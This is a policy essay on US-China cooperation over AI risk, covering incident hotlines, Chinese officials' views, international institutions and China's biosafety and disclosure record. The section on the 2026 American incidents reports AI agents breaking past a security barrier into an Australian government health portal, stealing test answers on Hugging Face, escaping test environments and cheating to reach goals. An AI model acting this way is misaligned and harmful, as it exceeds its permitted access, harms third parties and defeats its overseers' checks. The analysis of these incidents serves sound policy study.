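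In a race, cheating can be much more harmful. In the earlier race example, the careful home country had an 80% chance of finishing first and a 2% risk, its rival had a 30% risk, and the total risk was 7.6%. A treaty that both sides kept, and that cut the rival's risk to 2%, would lower the total to 2%. But if the home country slowed down as the treaty required, the rival secretly did not, and the home country's chance of finishing first fell to 50%, the total would be 16%. With these invented numbers, signing is better than acting alone only if the chance of a secret breach is below 40%.

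Verification is valuable because it lowers that chance. It only has to catch most large breaches early enough for the other side to speed up again. A treaty whose inspectors needed two years to notice a breach would be of little use to a country with a lead of six to nine months.

The agreements of 2026 do not carry this danger, because they do not call for anyone to slow down. If they do harm, they will do so by giving the impression that the two governments have dealt with the problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the modest September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".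 On that view, the alternative to a modest agreement is no agreement, and it would be a mistake to reject a modest one for falling short of what *A Narrow Path* proposes.

### What the incident channel could do

A hotline can affect how governments respond after an AI agent escapes, though it cannot prevent the escape. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* passage quoted by the Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent retaliation for an accident, and in the worst cases that retaliation might do far more damage than the agent.

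But a government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, a warning would need details the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and logs of its actions. The same details could reveal how a model works or where the victim's network is weak. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect this information.

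An early enough warning can also reduce the direct damage. If a Chinese developer reported an escaped agent within hours, American companies could block the agent's addresses and fix the flaws it was using. Unlike most defences, this one would depend on the other country's goodwill.

Whether the channel also makes future accidents less likely depends mostly on how serious an incident must be before governments report it. If they report only disasters on the scale of Chan's hospital, they will rarely use the channel and will learn little between crises. Reporting failures that did no serious harm as well would let each side learn from the other's mistakes and correct them in its own systems. But these reports are the most embarrassing to make, because nobody abroad would otherwise have known about the failures. A sensible compromise would be to send urgent warnings only about serious incidents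 and discuss smaller ones at the regular meetings. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest way to make progress at those meetings is to compare how each country sees the risks.

Preventing accidents would require action before a system is released, and Gilad Abiri argues in the Caixin article that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do at that stage. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a start, though testing methods are among the riskier things to share. The governments would reveal less by agreeing on which tests developers must run than by exchanging the tests themselves. Each could enforce such an agreement through its own regulators, without admitting foreign inspectors, but could not be sure that the other's tests were any good.

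## How the question looks from Beijing and from third countries

Chinese officials also worry about powerful foreign AI that their own laws do not reach. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator about the risks of AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

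A summary on the Chinese financial site JRJ, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), gives all six of the risks he listed. Remler also found six kinds of risk in Chinese AI, and the two lists are surprisingly similar:

| Chen's risk to China | What he has in mind | Closest risk in Remler's report |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces mass-producing fake videos and rumours | Chinese influence campaigns |
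| Cyberattack | American models that find software flaws quickly and in bulk | Chinese cyber operations |
| Leaks and espionage | Chinese users giving sensitive information to foreign AI products | Openings for Chinese espionage |
| Unequal development | Export blacklists, technology controls and closed ecosystems | Chinese dominance and foreign dependence |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability | None |
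| Warfare | AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran | A stronger Chinese military |

Most of Chen's list concerns what foreign governments, spies and political opponents might do with AI that works, and none of its six headings is loss of control. Better-aligned American models would therefore do little to reassure him, just as better-aligned Chinese models would do little to reassure Remler.

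Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. But the hackers in Changsha used Claude against Chinese victims, and no Chinese safety rule could have made it refuse.

His complaint about closed ecosystems is about safety as well as commerce. American officials can download Kimi K3 and test it for as long as they like, but Chinese officials can't do the same with Mythos, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights and blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services. They have to rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Chinese companies also can't buy access to Claude to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

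Military accidents are another worry. The Chinese state television programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV, 2026) retold a CNN report about an American naval patrol. A chatbot used by an intelligence analyst had misidentified the cargo of an ordinary merchant ship, and a report based on its answer said the ship was carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board when an officer rechecked the report, discovered that AI had helped write it, and caught the mistake.

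Some Chinese commentators think American warnings about Chinese AI are mainly an excuse. When the journal *Wenhua Zongheng* published a translation of Remler's report, it wrote in its introduction (2026) that the report's various "security threats" served to lobby for suppressing China. That may be true of some people who cite the report, but nobody can tell from their motives whether GoLaxy runs influence campaigns, or from Chen's own political motives whether Mythos is dangerous.

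### Caution without slowing down

Xi Jinping has spoken about loss of control more directly than Chen did. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as well as laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes the speech. MIRI collected these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so the memo is more reliable on what Chinese leaders have said than on what they would concede.

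"Human control" may also mean something narrower in Beijing than it does to an AI researcher. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, says that in China it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. The two meanings overlap, since a party that wants to control everything does not want an AI it cannot switch off, but they differ when the party itself wants to use an obedient system against someone.

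None of this means that Beijing supports slowing down. When American technology executives began calling for a slower pace in September, Beijing urged American companies not to hype the risks, according to a New York Times report relayed by UDN in *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*. Two months later, an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down either, and that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view. Sheehan called it the strongest language about such a danger in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

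The country in second place in AI can believe the technology is dangerous and still have reason to distrust the leader's proposal that everyone slow down, because a pause would preserve the leader's advantage. American export controls make that suspicion more plausible in Beijing. Americans who hear China warn about human survival while its developers keep building AI may in turn conclude that the warning is insincere.

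Some people in China call for more caution. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in an interview headed "Better slow than sorry" in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

Li Yan leads research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under Chen's ministry. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li comes close to the weakest-link view, writing that all of humanity would bear the consequences of any serious accident and that a single country has almost no room for trial and error. Li proposes that China and the United States notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. Li also suggests that China share its experience with rules for algorithms, synthetic media and agents,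 and that the United States share its experience with deploying frontier models safely and exchanging information between companies and government.

But Li also wants limits on competition, one of which is that neither country should cut the other's supply chain. That would rule out much of American chip policy. Li does not quite propose the trade of safety for chips that Sheehan warned against, but an American negotiator could easily interpret it that way.

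In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) argues for cooperation and says less about chips. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and takes part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. Like LaRoche, Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack, and so recommends better communication about incidents, joint discussion of safety tests, and confidence-building measures for military AI.

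The article calls for "a shift in mindset" in Washington but describes Beijing as already open to dialogue and names nothing China should change. In a later article for *Foreign Policy*, Xiao saw the two countries converging on the importance of safety. The evidence included public remarks by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu about safety testing and responsible deployment, though such remarks are weaker evidence than test results would be.

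Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes rules that are more specific than the Shenzhen statements about keeping people involved. According to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants to bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify very different amounts of autonomy. This looks like the most useful of the Chinese proposals, and it would not require either side to reveal how its models work.

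### The American incidents of 2026

In 2026, Chinese critics could cite a real accident instead of a hypothetical one. The clearest case of harm crossing a border came from OpenAI, and the victim was Australia, an American ally.

In June an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data when it ran into a security barrier. According to CCTV, the agent got past it on its own, entered a government health data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this only during a review in August, informed the Australian government by email on 10 September and apologised publicly on 28 September. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called such incidents unacceptable.

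CCTV calls this the first time anywhere that an AI broke into a government system by itself, though earlier cases may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

Australia waited nearly three months to hear about the intrusion, but OpenAI did not know about it for most of that time. The email came at least ten days and at most about six weeks after the discovery in August. A law requiring companies to tell victims immediately would have removed only the delay after discovery. To shorten the rest, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely.

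The Hugging Face case was different, because the victim found the break-in first. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An early account in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says the agents stole the answers to the test they were taking. METR, which investigated later, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

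Hugging Face is an American company, so the direct damage stayed in the United States. But developers in many countries use its platform, and the agents could presumably have reached a foreign company just as easily. Models from Anthropic have also broken out of test environments.

The United States has probably published more research on frontier AI safety than any other country, and these incidents happened anyway. American safety work may well have prevented other incidents, but it did not protect the Australian portal, and no rule that Australia imposed on its own developers could have protected it either. The Hugging Face incident began during a safety exercise. A company that wants to know whether its agents can hack has to let them try, so the testing needs strong precautions.

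### Whether American AI is the more dangerous

American companies may notice or admit to more incidents than Chinese companies do, so the higher number of known American incidents does not show that American AI is more dangerous than Chinese AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies find and publish half of their incidents and Chinese companies a tenth of theirs. If five American incidents and one Chinese incident were published, each country's companies would have had about ten. If the American companies also ran ten times as many agents, each American agent would be a tenth as likely to cause an incident. With different assumptions, the American agents would look worse, and nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers.

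American developers also have the more capable models, and a weaker agent may fail to break into anything even if its developer is careless. A small number of Chinese incidents could therefore mean that Chinese developers are careful, that they hide their accidents, or that their agents aren't yet capable enough to cause many. The last explanation will become less plausible as Chinese models improve.

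Some evidence suggests that the problem is common to current models wherever they come from. Chatham House cites UK AISI research, published in the week the Hugging Face story broke, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. Chatham House concludes that where a model was built is a poor guide to how governments should regulate it. That goes a bit far, since models that sometimes cheat can still differ in how often they do it and in how well their developers contain the results.

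The incidents weaken Drexel and Kelley's 2023 argument that an AI disaster is most likely to start in China, because the best-documented warnings so far have come from America. They also weaken the case for treating an American lead as protection against accidents, because the most capable models were the ones that escaped. They are irrelevant to Remler's argument about state use, since neither OpenAI nor the American government intended the agents to enter an Australian portal.

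### Countries with two foreign suppliers

Britain and Australia have little control over American or Chinese developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. In the earlier example where either of two countries could cause a catastrophe, each had a 10% risk, for a combined risk of 19%. A third country that built no frontier AI would also face a 19% risk, and strict laws on its own developers would not reduce it.

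Britain could lower the total risk a little by helping the other two countries. If British research cut each country's risk from 10% to 9%, the total would fall from 19% to 17.2%. Chatham House thinks Britain can do most in this way, because UK AISI has the expertise to test frontier models and some credibility as a neutral judge. Testing methods are partly a best-shot good, so one good institute can help people in countries that have none.

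UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation, though, and tests before release come too late for some accidents. Chatham House points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened inside a private research environment, before the point when the new voluntary American arrangements let anyone review a model. British testers would need access to models during development to catch that kind of failure.

Britain and Australia can still make rules for AI that runs on their territory. Britain could set security standards for companies that host Kimi K3, and Australia could do the same for agents that handle health records. Britain also needs to be careful with its own testing, because a country can cause a small version of the problem without building a frontier model, as happened when agents got out of control in UK AISI's cyber test.

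A ban on Chinese models would do less for safety. Chatham House argues that Britain should not copy one if the United States introduces it, because the cost would fall on small companies that can't afford American prices. It cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A ban might protect some users from hidden flaws or political slant, but it would not stop an escaped agent or a foreign hacker. Either can attack a portal in a country that has never bought anything from the model's developer, so a ban on American models would have the same limit.

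Australia has some leverage over American companies because they want to do business there. It could require any company selling AI services in Australia to report intrusions promptly. That requirement would have less effect on a developer that gives its model weights away and has no Australian customers to lose.

A country that relies on foreign suppliers also risks having a foreign government interrupt the supply. *Wenhua Zongheng* notes that the United States restricted Russia's use of some American software and information services after the full-scale war in Ukraine began. China might also restrict access to its models. According to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download the companies' model weights.

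A British company that has already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep running it after such a decision, though it might not get the next version. A company that uses a closed American model over the internet could lose access overnight. Open weights therefore protect better against being cut off, even if they are worse for preventing misuse. A government can reasonably want its hospitals to have a model that nobody can take away while also wanting to keep such models from hackers.

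### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI than about which superpower's model is safer. China has built an institution to address that concern, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi announced in his Shanghai speech. He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance, and promised to help countries of the Global South build their own AI abilities.

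Chatham House counts 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal and Pakistan. It places all of them in the Global South, although Russia is one of them. China plans to provide about 5,000 training opportunities through centres linked to bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Chinese models make the offer more attractive because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times.

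This could improve safety modestly. Li Yan argues that countries without the computing power or trained people to govern AI can become weak spots that endanger everyone else. A Senegalese official who can secure a hosted model or recognise an attack by an agent makes Senegal less likely to become one. Similarly, in Barrett's polio example, rich countries had good reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

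But neither training nor cheap models would give Senegal a say in how Moonshot tests its next model. Chatham House criticises both Beijing and Washington for concentrating on who may have AI and paying too little attention to what the models do. China says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. However, WAICO gives China an organisation in which it has much more influence than it has at the UN.

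China wants the members' support in setting international rules, so they could ask for something in return, such as prompt notice when a Chinese agent gets into one of their systems. Australia did not get prompt notice from OpenAI, despite its many ties to the United States.

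## What China's biosafety and disclosure record shows

People who expect an AI disaster to start in China often point to how the country has handled dangerous biology. In an interview he and Kelley gave to Joe Webster, Drexel cited the SARS and Covid-19 outbreaks and a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. Neither gave figures for any of these cases in the interview.

The record could show that accidents are more likely in China or that the rest of the world hears about them later. A foreign government would prepare differently for each.

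### The Beijing and Lanzhou leaks

SARS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China in late 2002 and killed 774 people worldwide. It had been under control for months when it reappeared in Beijing in spring 2004. The source was a virology institute belonging to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). A graduate student who had worked there fell ill on 25 March, and a researcher on 17 April. The student had gone home to Anhui province by train, and her mother, who looked after her, caught the disease and died. Nine people fell ill in all, and the authorities quarantined nearly a thousand others.

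Neither of the two had knowingly handled live virus. Investigators blamed a batch of material that the institute had treated to kill the virus. Nobody had properly checked that the treatment worked before staff used the material in an ordinary laboratory. Live SARS virus should be handled only in laboratories with sealed doors and filtered air, rated at least BSL-3 on the four-level biosafety scale.

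The health ministry announced the first suspected case on 22 April, four weeks after the student fell ill. Much of that delay occurred because doctors did not recognise her pneumonia as SARS until a nurse who had treated her also became ill. The government then closed the institute within a day or so. The head of China CDC resigned that summer, and in November the government issued its first general regulation for laboratories that handle pathogens. Researchers in Singapore and Taiwan had also caught SARS in laboratories during the previous eight months, but had not infected anyone else.

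The leak in Lanzhou, a city in north-western China, was much larger. A state-owned factory there made a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease of livestock that can give people fever and joint pain for months. From 24 July to 20 August 2019 the factory used expired disinfectant, which failed to kill the bacteria in its waste gas. The wind carried the bacteria to a nearby veterinary research institute.

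Students and staff at the institute began testing positive in November, and the city explained the cause in late December. It did not publish a large count until September 2020, when it had tested 21,847 people and confirmed 3,245 infections. By November 2020 the total was 6,620. Georgios Pappas, a Greek physician, later estimated that there were more than 10,000 infections and asked whether this was the largest laboratory accident in the history of infectious diseases. Nobody is known to have died. The factory apologised and lost its licence to make the vaccine.

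Monitoring failed for the first three months, when nobody outside the factory seems to have noticed the leak. The nine months between the explanation and the September count look more like a failure to disclose, although the health system was mostly occupied with Covid-19 by then.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, had deliberately altered human embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The embryos' fathers had HIV, and He hoped to make the children resistant to it. Twin girls had already been born by then, and a third child was born in 2019.

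Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited implanting gene-edited human embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Investigators found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime in itself.

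The world learned of the experiment within weeks of the birth, mostly because He Jiankui wanted it to. Until then he had kept the project secret, and several American scientists who knew of it had also kept quiet. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the experiment on the day the news spread, which is hard to reconcile with a general Chinese indifference to risk. Still, a researcher who wanted to be first got past a weak rule, and nobody in authority noticed for well over a year.

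### How China reported SARS and Covid-19

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. Twelve weeks later, on 11 February 2003, the government reported 305 cases and five deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). In early April the health minister said Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that a single army hospital had 60. On 20 April the official count for Beijing rose from 37 to 339, and the party dismissed the minister and the city's mayor. China then built an electronic system through which hospitals could report dangerous diseases directly to the national authorities.

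News of Covid-19 reached the public faster. The earliest known patients fell ill in Wuhan in early December 2019, and the city announced a cluster of 27 pneumonia cases on 31 December. The New York Times later reported that local officials had kept the first cases out of the electronic system. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. On 3 January 2020 the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission.

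Several Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome within days of that order. A team in Shanghai published it on 11 January, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Officials first said publicly on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

The time between the first known illness and a public announcement therefore fell from twelve weeks to about four. In both outbreaks, though, officials understated the situation after they began reporting it, and doctors or scientists who told the public more took a personal risk.

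### The origin of Covid-19

Covid-19 would dominate China's safety record if it came from a laboratory. WHO estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. An international advisory group studied the virus's origin for more than three years. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group judged natural spread from an animal to be the best-supported explanation but said that the origin has not been established.

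The best evidence for an animal source comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and DNA from animals that can catch it. Many early patients who had no known link to the market lived close to it. But nobody found an infected animal there, and many animals were probably gone before anyone could test them. The closest known bat viruses, from China and Laos, are too distantly related to be the direct source. An infected person may instead have brought the virus to the market, where it spread.

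The group said it could neither rule out nor prove an accidental leak. China had refused WHO's request for staff health records, safety audits and other documents from laboratories in Wuhan, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. International experts who visited in 2021 did not physically inspect the institute, but heard verbal assurances that it followed proper procedures. The group found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate engineering of the virus over natural evolution, but said biological data could not refute engineering.

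China also withheld data relevant to the animal explanation. According to WHO (2025), China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. Its refusals therefore don't show that it is hiding a laboratory accident in particular. American intelligence agencies suggested in 2021 that the Chinese government itself did not know what an investigation might find and resented what it saw as political pressure.

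In an April 2025 white paper, China said that the work on its own territory was finished and that the virus had arrived from abroad on frozen goods. The group found no new evidence for this. China has proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead.

Members of the group from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member resigned. A Cuban member objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. In *COVID's origins*, a comment in *Nature*, 23 of the 27 original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin, but that the origin can't be certain without more data.

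American intelligence agencies are divided over how the Covid-19 pandemic began. In 2023 the FBI and the Energy Department thought a laboratory incident was the most likely cause, though for different reasons. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured natural exposure. The CIA and one other agency could not decide. Almost all the agencies agreed that the virus had not been genetically engineered. They had found no direct evidence of a biosafety incident at a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic.

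The CIA has since changed its assessment. U.S. Right To Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memo in which the CIA leaned towards a research-related incident, with low confidence. The four agencies and the council still favoured a natural origin. News reports at the time said the CIA's change did not rest on new intelligence.

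Germany's foreign intelligence service put the chance of an accidental release from the Wuhan institute at 80–90% in 2020, according to German newspaper reports cited by Global News. The BBC's *German spy agency 'believed Covid likely started in lab'* reports that the service had indications of safety violations there but no definitive proof.

American politics has not clarified where COVID-19 came from. *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a page published in June 2026 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then led by Tulsi Gabbard, presents a laboratory origin as fact. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the intelligence agencies still had no definitive conclusion. Anthony Fauci, a former senior US health official, has repeatedly denied misleading Congress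 or covering up the virus's origins.

A reader who puts the chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory at 20% will judge China's accident record very differently from one who puts it at 80%, and the published evidence doesn't rule out either estimate. Both can judge China's disclosure record the same way, because China withheld the data whatever the origin. The United States and Germany also withheld information. WHO asked them for the material behind their intelligence assessments and had not received it by June 2025, and Germany kept its assessment secret for five years.

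### Accidents in other countries

Laboratories elsewhere have made similar mistakes. These are some of the best-documented cases:

| Accident | What went wrong | Harm | When the public learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | A military plant released anthrax spores into the air | At least 66 deaths | 1992, after 13 years of official claims about tainted meat |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus escaped through damaged drains | Infected livestock at eight premises | Officials named the site as a likely source within days; a full report took about five weeks |
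| Atlanta, United States, June 2014 | Staff moved anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead to less secure laboratories | About 80 staff possibly exposed, none ill | Six days after discovery |
| Bethesda, United States, July 2014 | Six vials of smallpox from the 1950s lay forgotten in a storeroom | None known | A week after discovery |

The accident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta was very similar to the one in Beijing ten years earlier. In both cases, staff trusted a method of killing a microbe without properly checking that it had worked, then moved the material somewhere with weaker protection. The Americans were luckier, and they also had antibiotics and a vaccine to give people who might have been exposed.

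American disclosure was also imperfect. In early 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory sent out a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu. The laboratory's staff learned of the mistake in May, but CDC leaders did not hear about it until July. They then published an account within days.

Sverdlovsk is the closest match for what people fear from a secretive state. The Soviet government could keep blaming tainted meat partly because foreign scientists could not visit. American and Russian researchers were later able to map where the victims had been, using hospital lists and weather records that had existed since 1979, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

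### Why counting accidents misleads

As with AI incidents, a country that looks harder for laboratory accidents finds more of them. Stuart Blacksell, a member of WHO's advisory group, and his colleagues searched journals and news reports from around the world for the years 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people who had caught infections in laboratories. A single type of salmonella caused half of those infections. In 2011, American investigators traced an outbreak of that type, with 109 known patients, to clinical and teaching laboratories. In a country without such investigators, doctors would probably have blamed food for most of those illnesses.

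American laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes must report possible releases and exposures to the government. In the late 2010s they made roughly 200 reports a year, and hardly any involved illness. China publishes no equivalent count, so a simple comparison would be between roughly 200 minor American incidents a year and a handful of large Chinese ones.

Comparing rates would be fairer, but it would require knowing the number of laboratories, how many hours people worked in them and how dangerous the work was. Few countries publish a full count of their laboratories, and almost none publish the hours worked or the level of danger. Nine SARS infections would be a far higher rate if ten Chinese laboratories were handling the virus in 2004 than if a hundred were.

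One way around this problem is to count only accidents too big to hide. Leaving Covid-19 aside, the two largest known escapes since 2000 that infected people outside a laboratory or factory were in Beijing and Lanzhou. If China did a fifth of the world's risky biological work and accidents were equally likely everywhere, the chance that both would happen there would be 4%, or 11% if it did a third of the work. This is some evidence that large accidents are more likely in China. But it rests on two events fifteen years apart, and choosing the category after seeing the cases can make a pattern look striking. For example, including escapes that infected only animals would add the one at Pirbright, in England.

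### The 2021 Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, brought together rules that had been spread across many ministries, covering infectious disease, laboratories, biotechnology, genetic data, invasive species and bioterrorism. Leaders had planned the law before Covid-19, and the pandemic sped it up. It puts a top Communist Party body for national security in charge of strategy and requires risk assessment, monitoring and emergency plans.

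The law separates reporting to the state from telling the public. People with a duty to report a disease may not conceal, falsify or delay the report, or stop anyone else from making one. But only designated government bodies may announce major biosecurity events and the results of investigations, and spreading false biosecurity information is an offence. The law would have supported Li Wenliang if he had reported his patients to the health authorities, but it would have done little for him when he warned his friends.

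China's revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, offers rewards for reporting suspected outbreaks and protects people from liability if their reports turn out to be wrong. This ought to encourage doctors to report sooner, though no epidemic has tested it yet.

China's enforcement of its biosafety rules is harder to judge than the rules themselves. The health, science and agriculture ministries still have overlapping duties, and in an emergency they have to combine separate procedures and data systems. China has also quickly built many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, which need enough trained staff, consistent accreditation and steady maintenance funding to run safely for decades. Other countries that expand such laboratories have the same difficulty. Without published inspection results or accident rates, outsiders cannot tell how well China is meeting these needs.

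A recent case from Wuhan shows that following the rules may not be enough. In 2025 scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology described a bat coronavirus, HKU5-CoV-2, that can enter human cells through the same receptor as the virus that causes Covid-19. They isolated it in a BSL-2 laboratory with extra air control, and the institute's biosafety committee had approved the work. After discussing this case, WHO's advisory group urged countries to consider a higher risk class for animal coronaviruses that might infect people. Nobody is known to have broken a rule, but the institute chose less protection than many foreign virologists would have wanted. Outsiders know about the laboratory conditions because the institute's scientists published them.

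### Does the record carry over to AI?

The people who supervise Chinese AI are mostly different from those who supervised these laboratories. Health and agriculture officials inspect laboratories and vaccine factories, while the internet regulator leads on AI models. A health inspector's failure to notice expired disinfectant is therefore very weak evidence about whether DeepSeek tests its models properly. Near the top, though, the same party leaders and security services deal with anything in either field that they consider a threat to national security. They would probably also decide whether foreigners hear about a serious AI accident.

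The fear of superiors that helped keep SARS and Covid-19 quiet would also affect an official whose city is home to a successful AI company. However, most leading Chinese AI developers are private companies, and several want foreign customers. They would lose some of those customers if they hid a breach and a foreign researcher discovered it. A state virology institute has much less foreign business to lose.

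He Jiankui's motive is the closest to an AI developer's, because he wanted to be first. American developers compete just as hard, so this motive would not make accidents more likely in China than in America.

Chinese secrecy depends on how political an event has become. Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 genome and the HKU5-CoV-2 work, and Chinese developers described their cryptocurrency-mining agent in a paper. The January 2020 order not to publish came once the authorities saw the virus as a matter of state. An AI incident that only wastes some of a company's computing time will probably be described in a paper if researchers find it interesting enough. If an agent broke into a foreign ministry, the authorities would be much more likely to forbid publication.

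AI accidents differ from biological ones mainly in the evidence they leave. A virus makes people ill wherever it spreads, and doctors in any country can identify it. Infected people carry antibodies for months or years, so officials in Lanzhou could count thousands of infections more than a year after the leak. The best record of an AI accident is often a log on the developer's servers, which the developer can delete. If an agent misbehaves in a Chinese data centre and the staff stop it, nobody outside has any evidence to examine.

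An agent that attacks an outside network leaves traces there, as the Hugging Face break-in did, though the victim may not be able to tell from them who was responsible. Foreigners can also download many Chinese models and test them for dangerous behaviour, whereas they had no such access to the laboratory samples stored in Wuhan. The secrecy problem is therefore worst for accidents that stay inside the company and for models whose weights it has not released.

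The same delay does more harm when the threat spreads faster. Twelve weeks of silence allowed SARS to spread through a province and then abroad. An AI agent can copy itself or attack thousands of machines within hours, so a warning delayed by even four weeks, as with the Beijing laboratory or the first Covid-19 cases, could come too late to stop the attack. The warning might still help people find and repair the damage.

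This record only weakly supports the claim that AI accidents are more likely in China. The Beijing and Lanzhou leaks were large, but ordinary lapses caused them. Such lapses also occur in well-run American and British institutions, and nobody knows how often they happen in each country. Even a higher rate of laboratory accidents in China would be poor evidence about AI, because different people do the work and different officials inspect it. Chinese biosafety therefore gives little reason to raise the estimate of the rival's risk in the earlier calculations.

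The claim that outsiders will learn of accidents later has much better support. Chinese authorities withheld or understated important information about SARS, Covid-19 and, for a time, Lanzhou, and they still refuse to share the Wuhan records. Officials at the level of government that handles both biology and AI policy made the most important of those decisions. However, reporting got faster between 2003 and 2019, and democracies also keep secrets, as WHO found when it asked for intelligence files.

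A country that accepts the second claim and doubts the first has no particular reason to expect a disaster in China, but it should not be reassured when it hears of none. It would do better to fund its own ways to detect an attack than to rely on a warning from Beijing. The record is also a reason to discuss small failures in the AI dialogue, since officials are less likely to consider those political.

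## What Chinese developers and regulators do about AI safety

The rules and habits of China's AI industry are better evidence of how carefully DeepSeek or Alibaba tests a model than the country's biosafety record is. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship, and its first rules for AI models were mostly about the content the models might generate.

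### What a chatbot must pass

Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. These requirements allow the regulator to hold up a launch. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while officials finished the rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect.

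The details of the test come from TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity that works under the CAC's guidance. In February 2024 it published a list of 31 kinds of harmful output:

- Eight are violations of "core socialist values", ranging from calls to overthrow the state to pornography.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by sex, age or region.
- Fourteen cover commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers.

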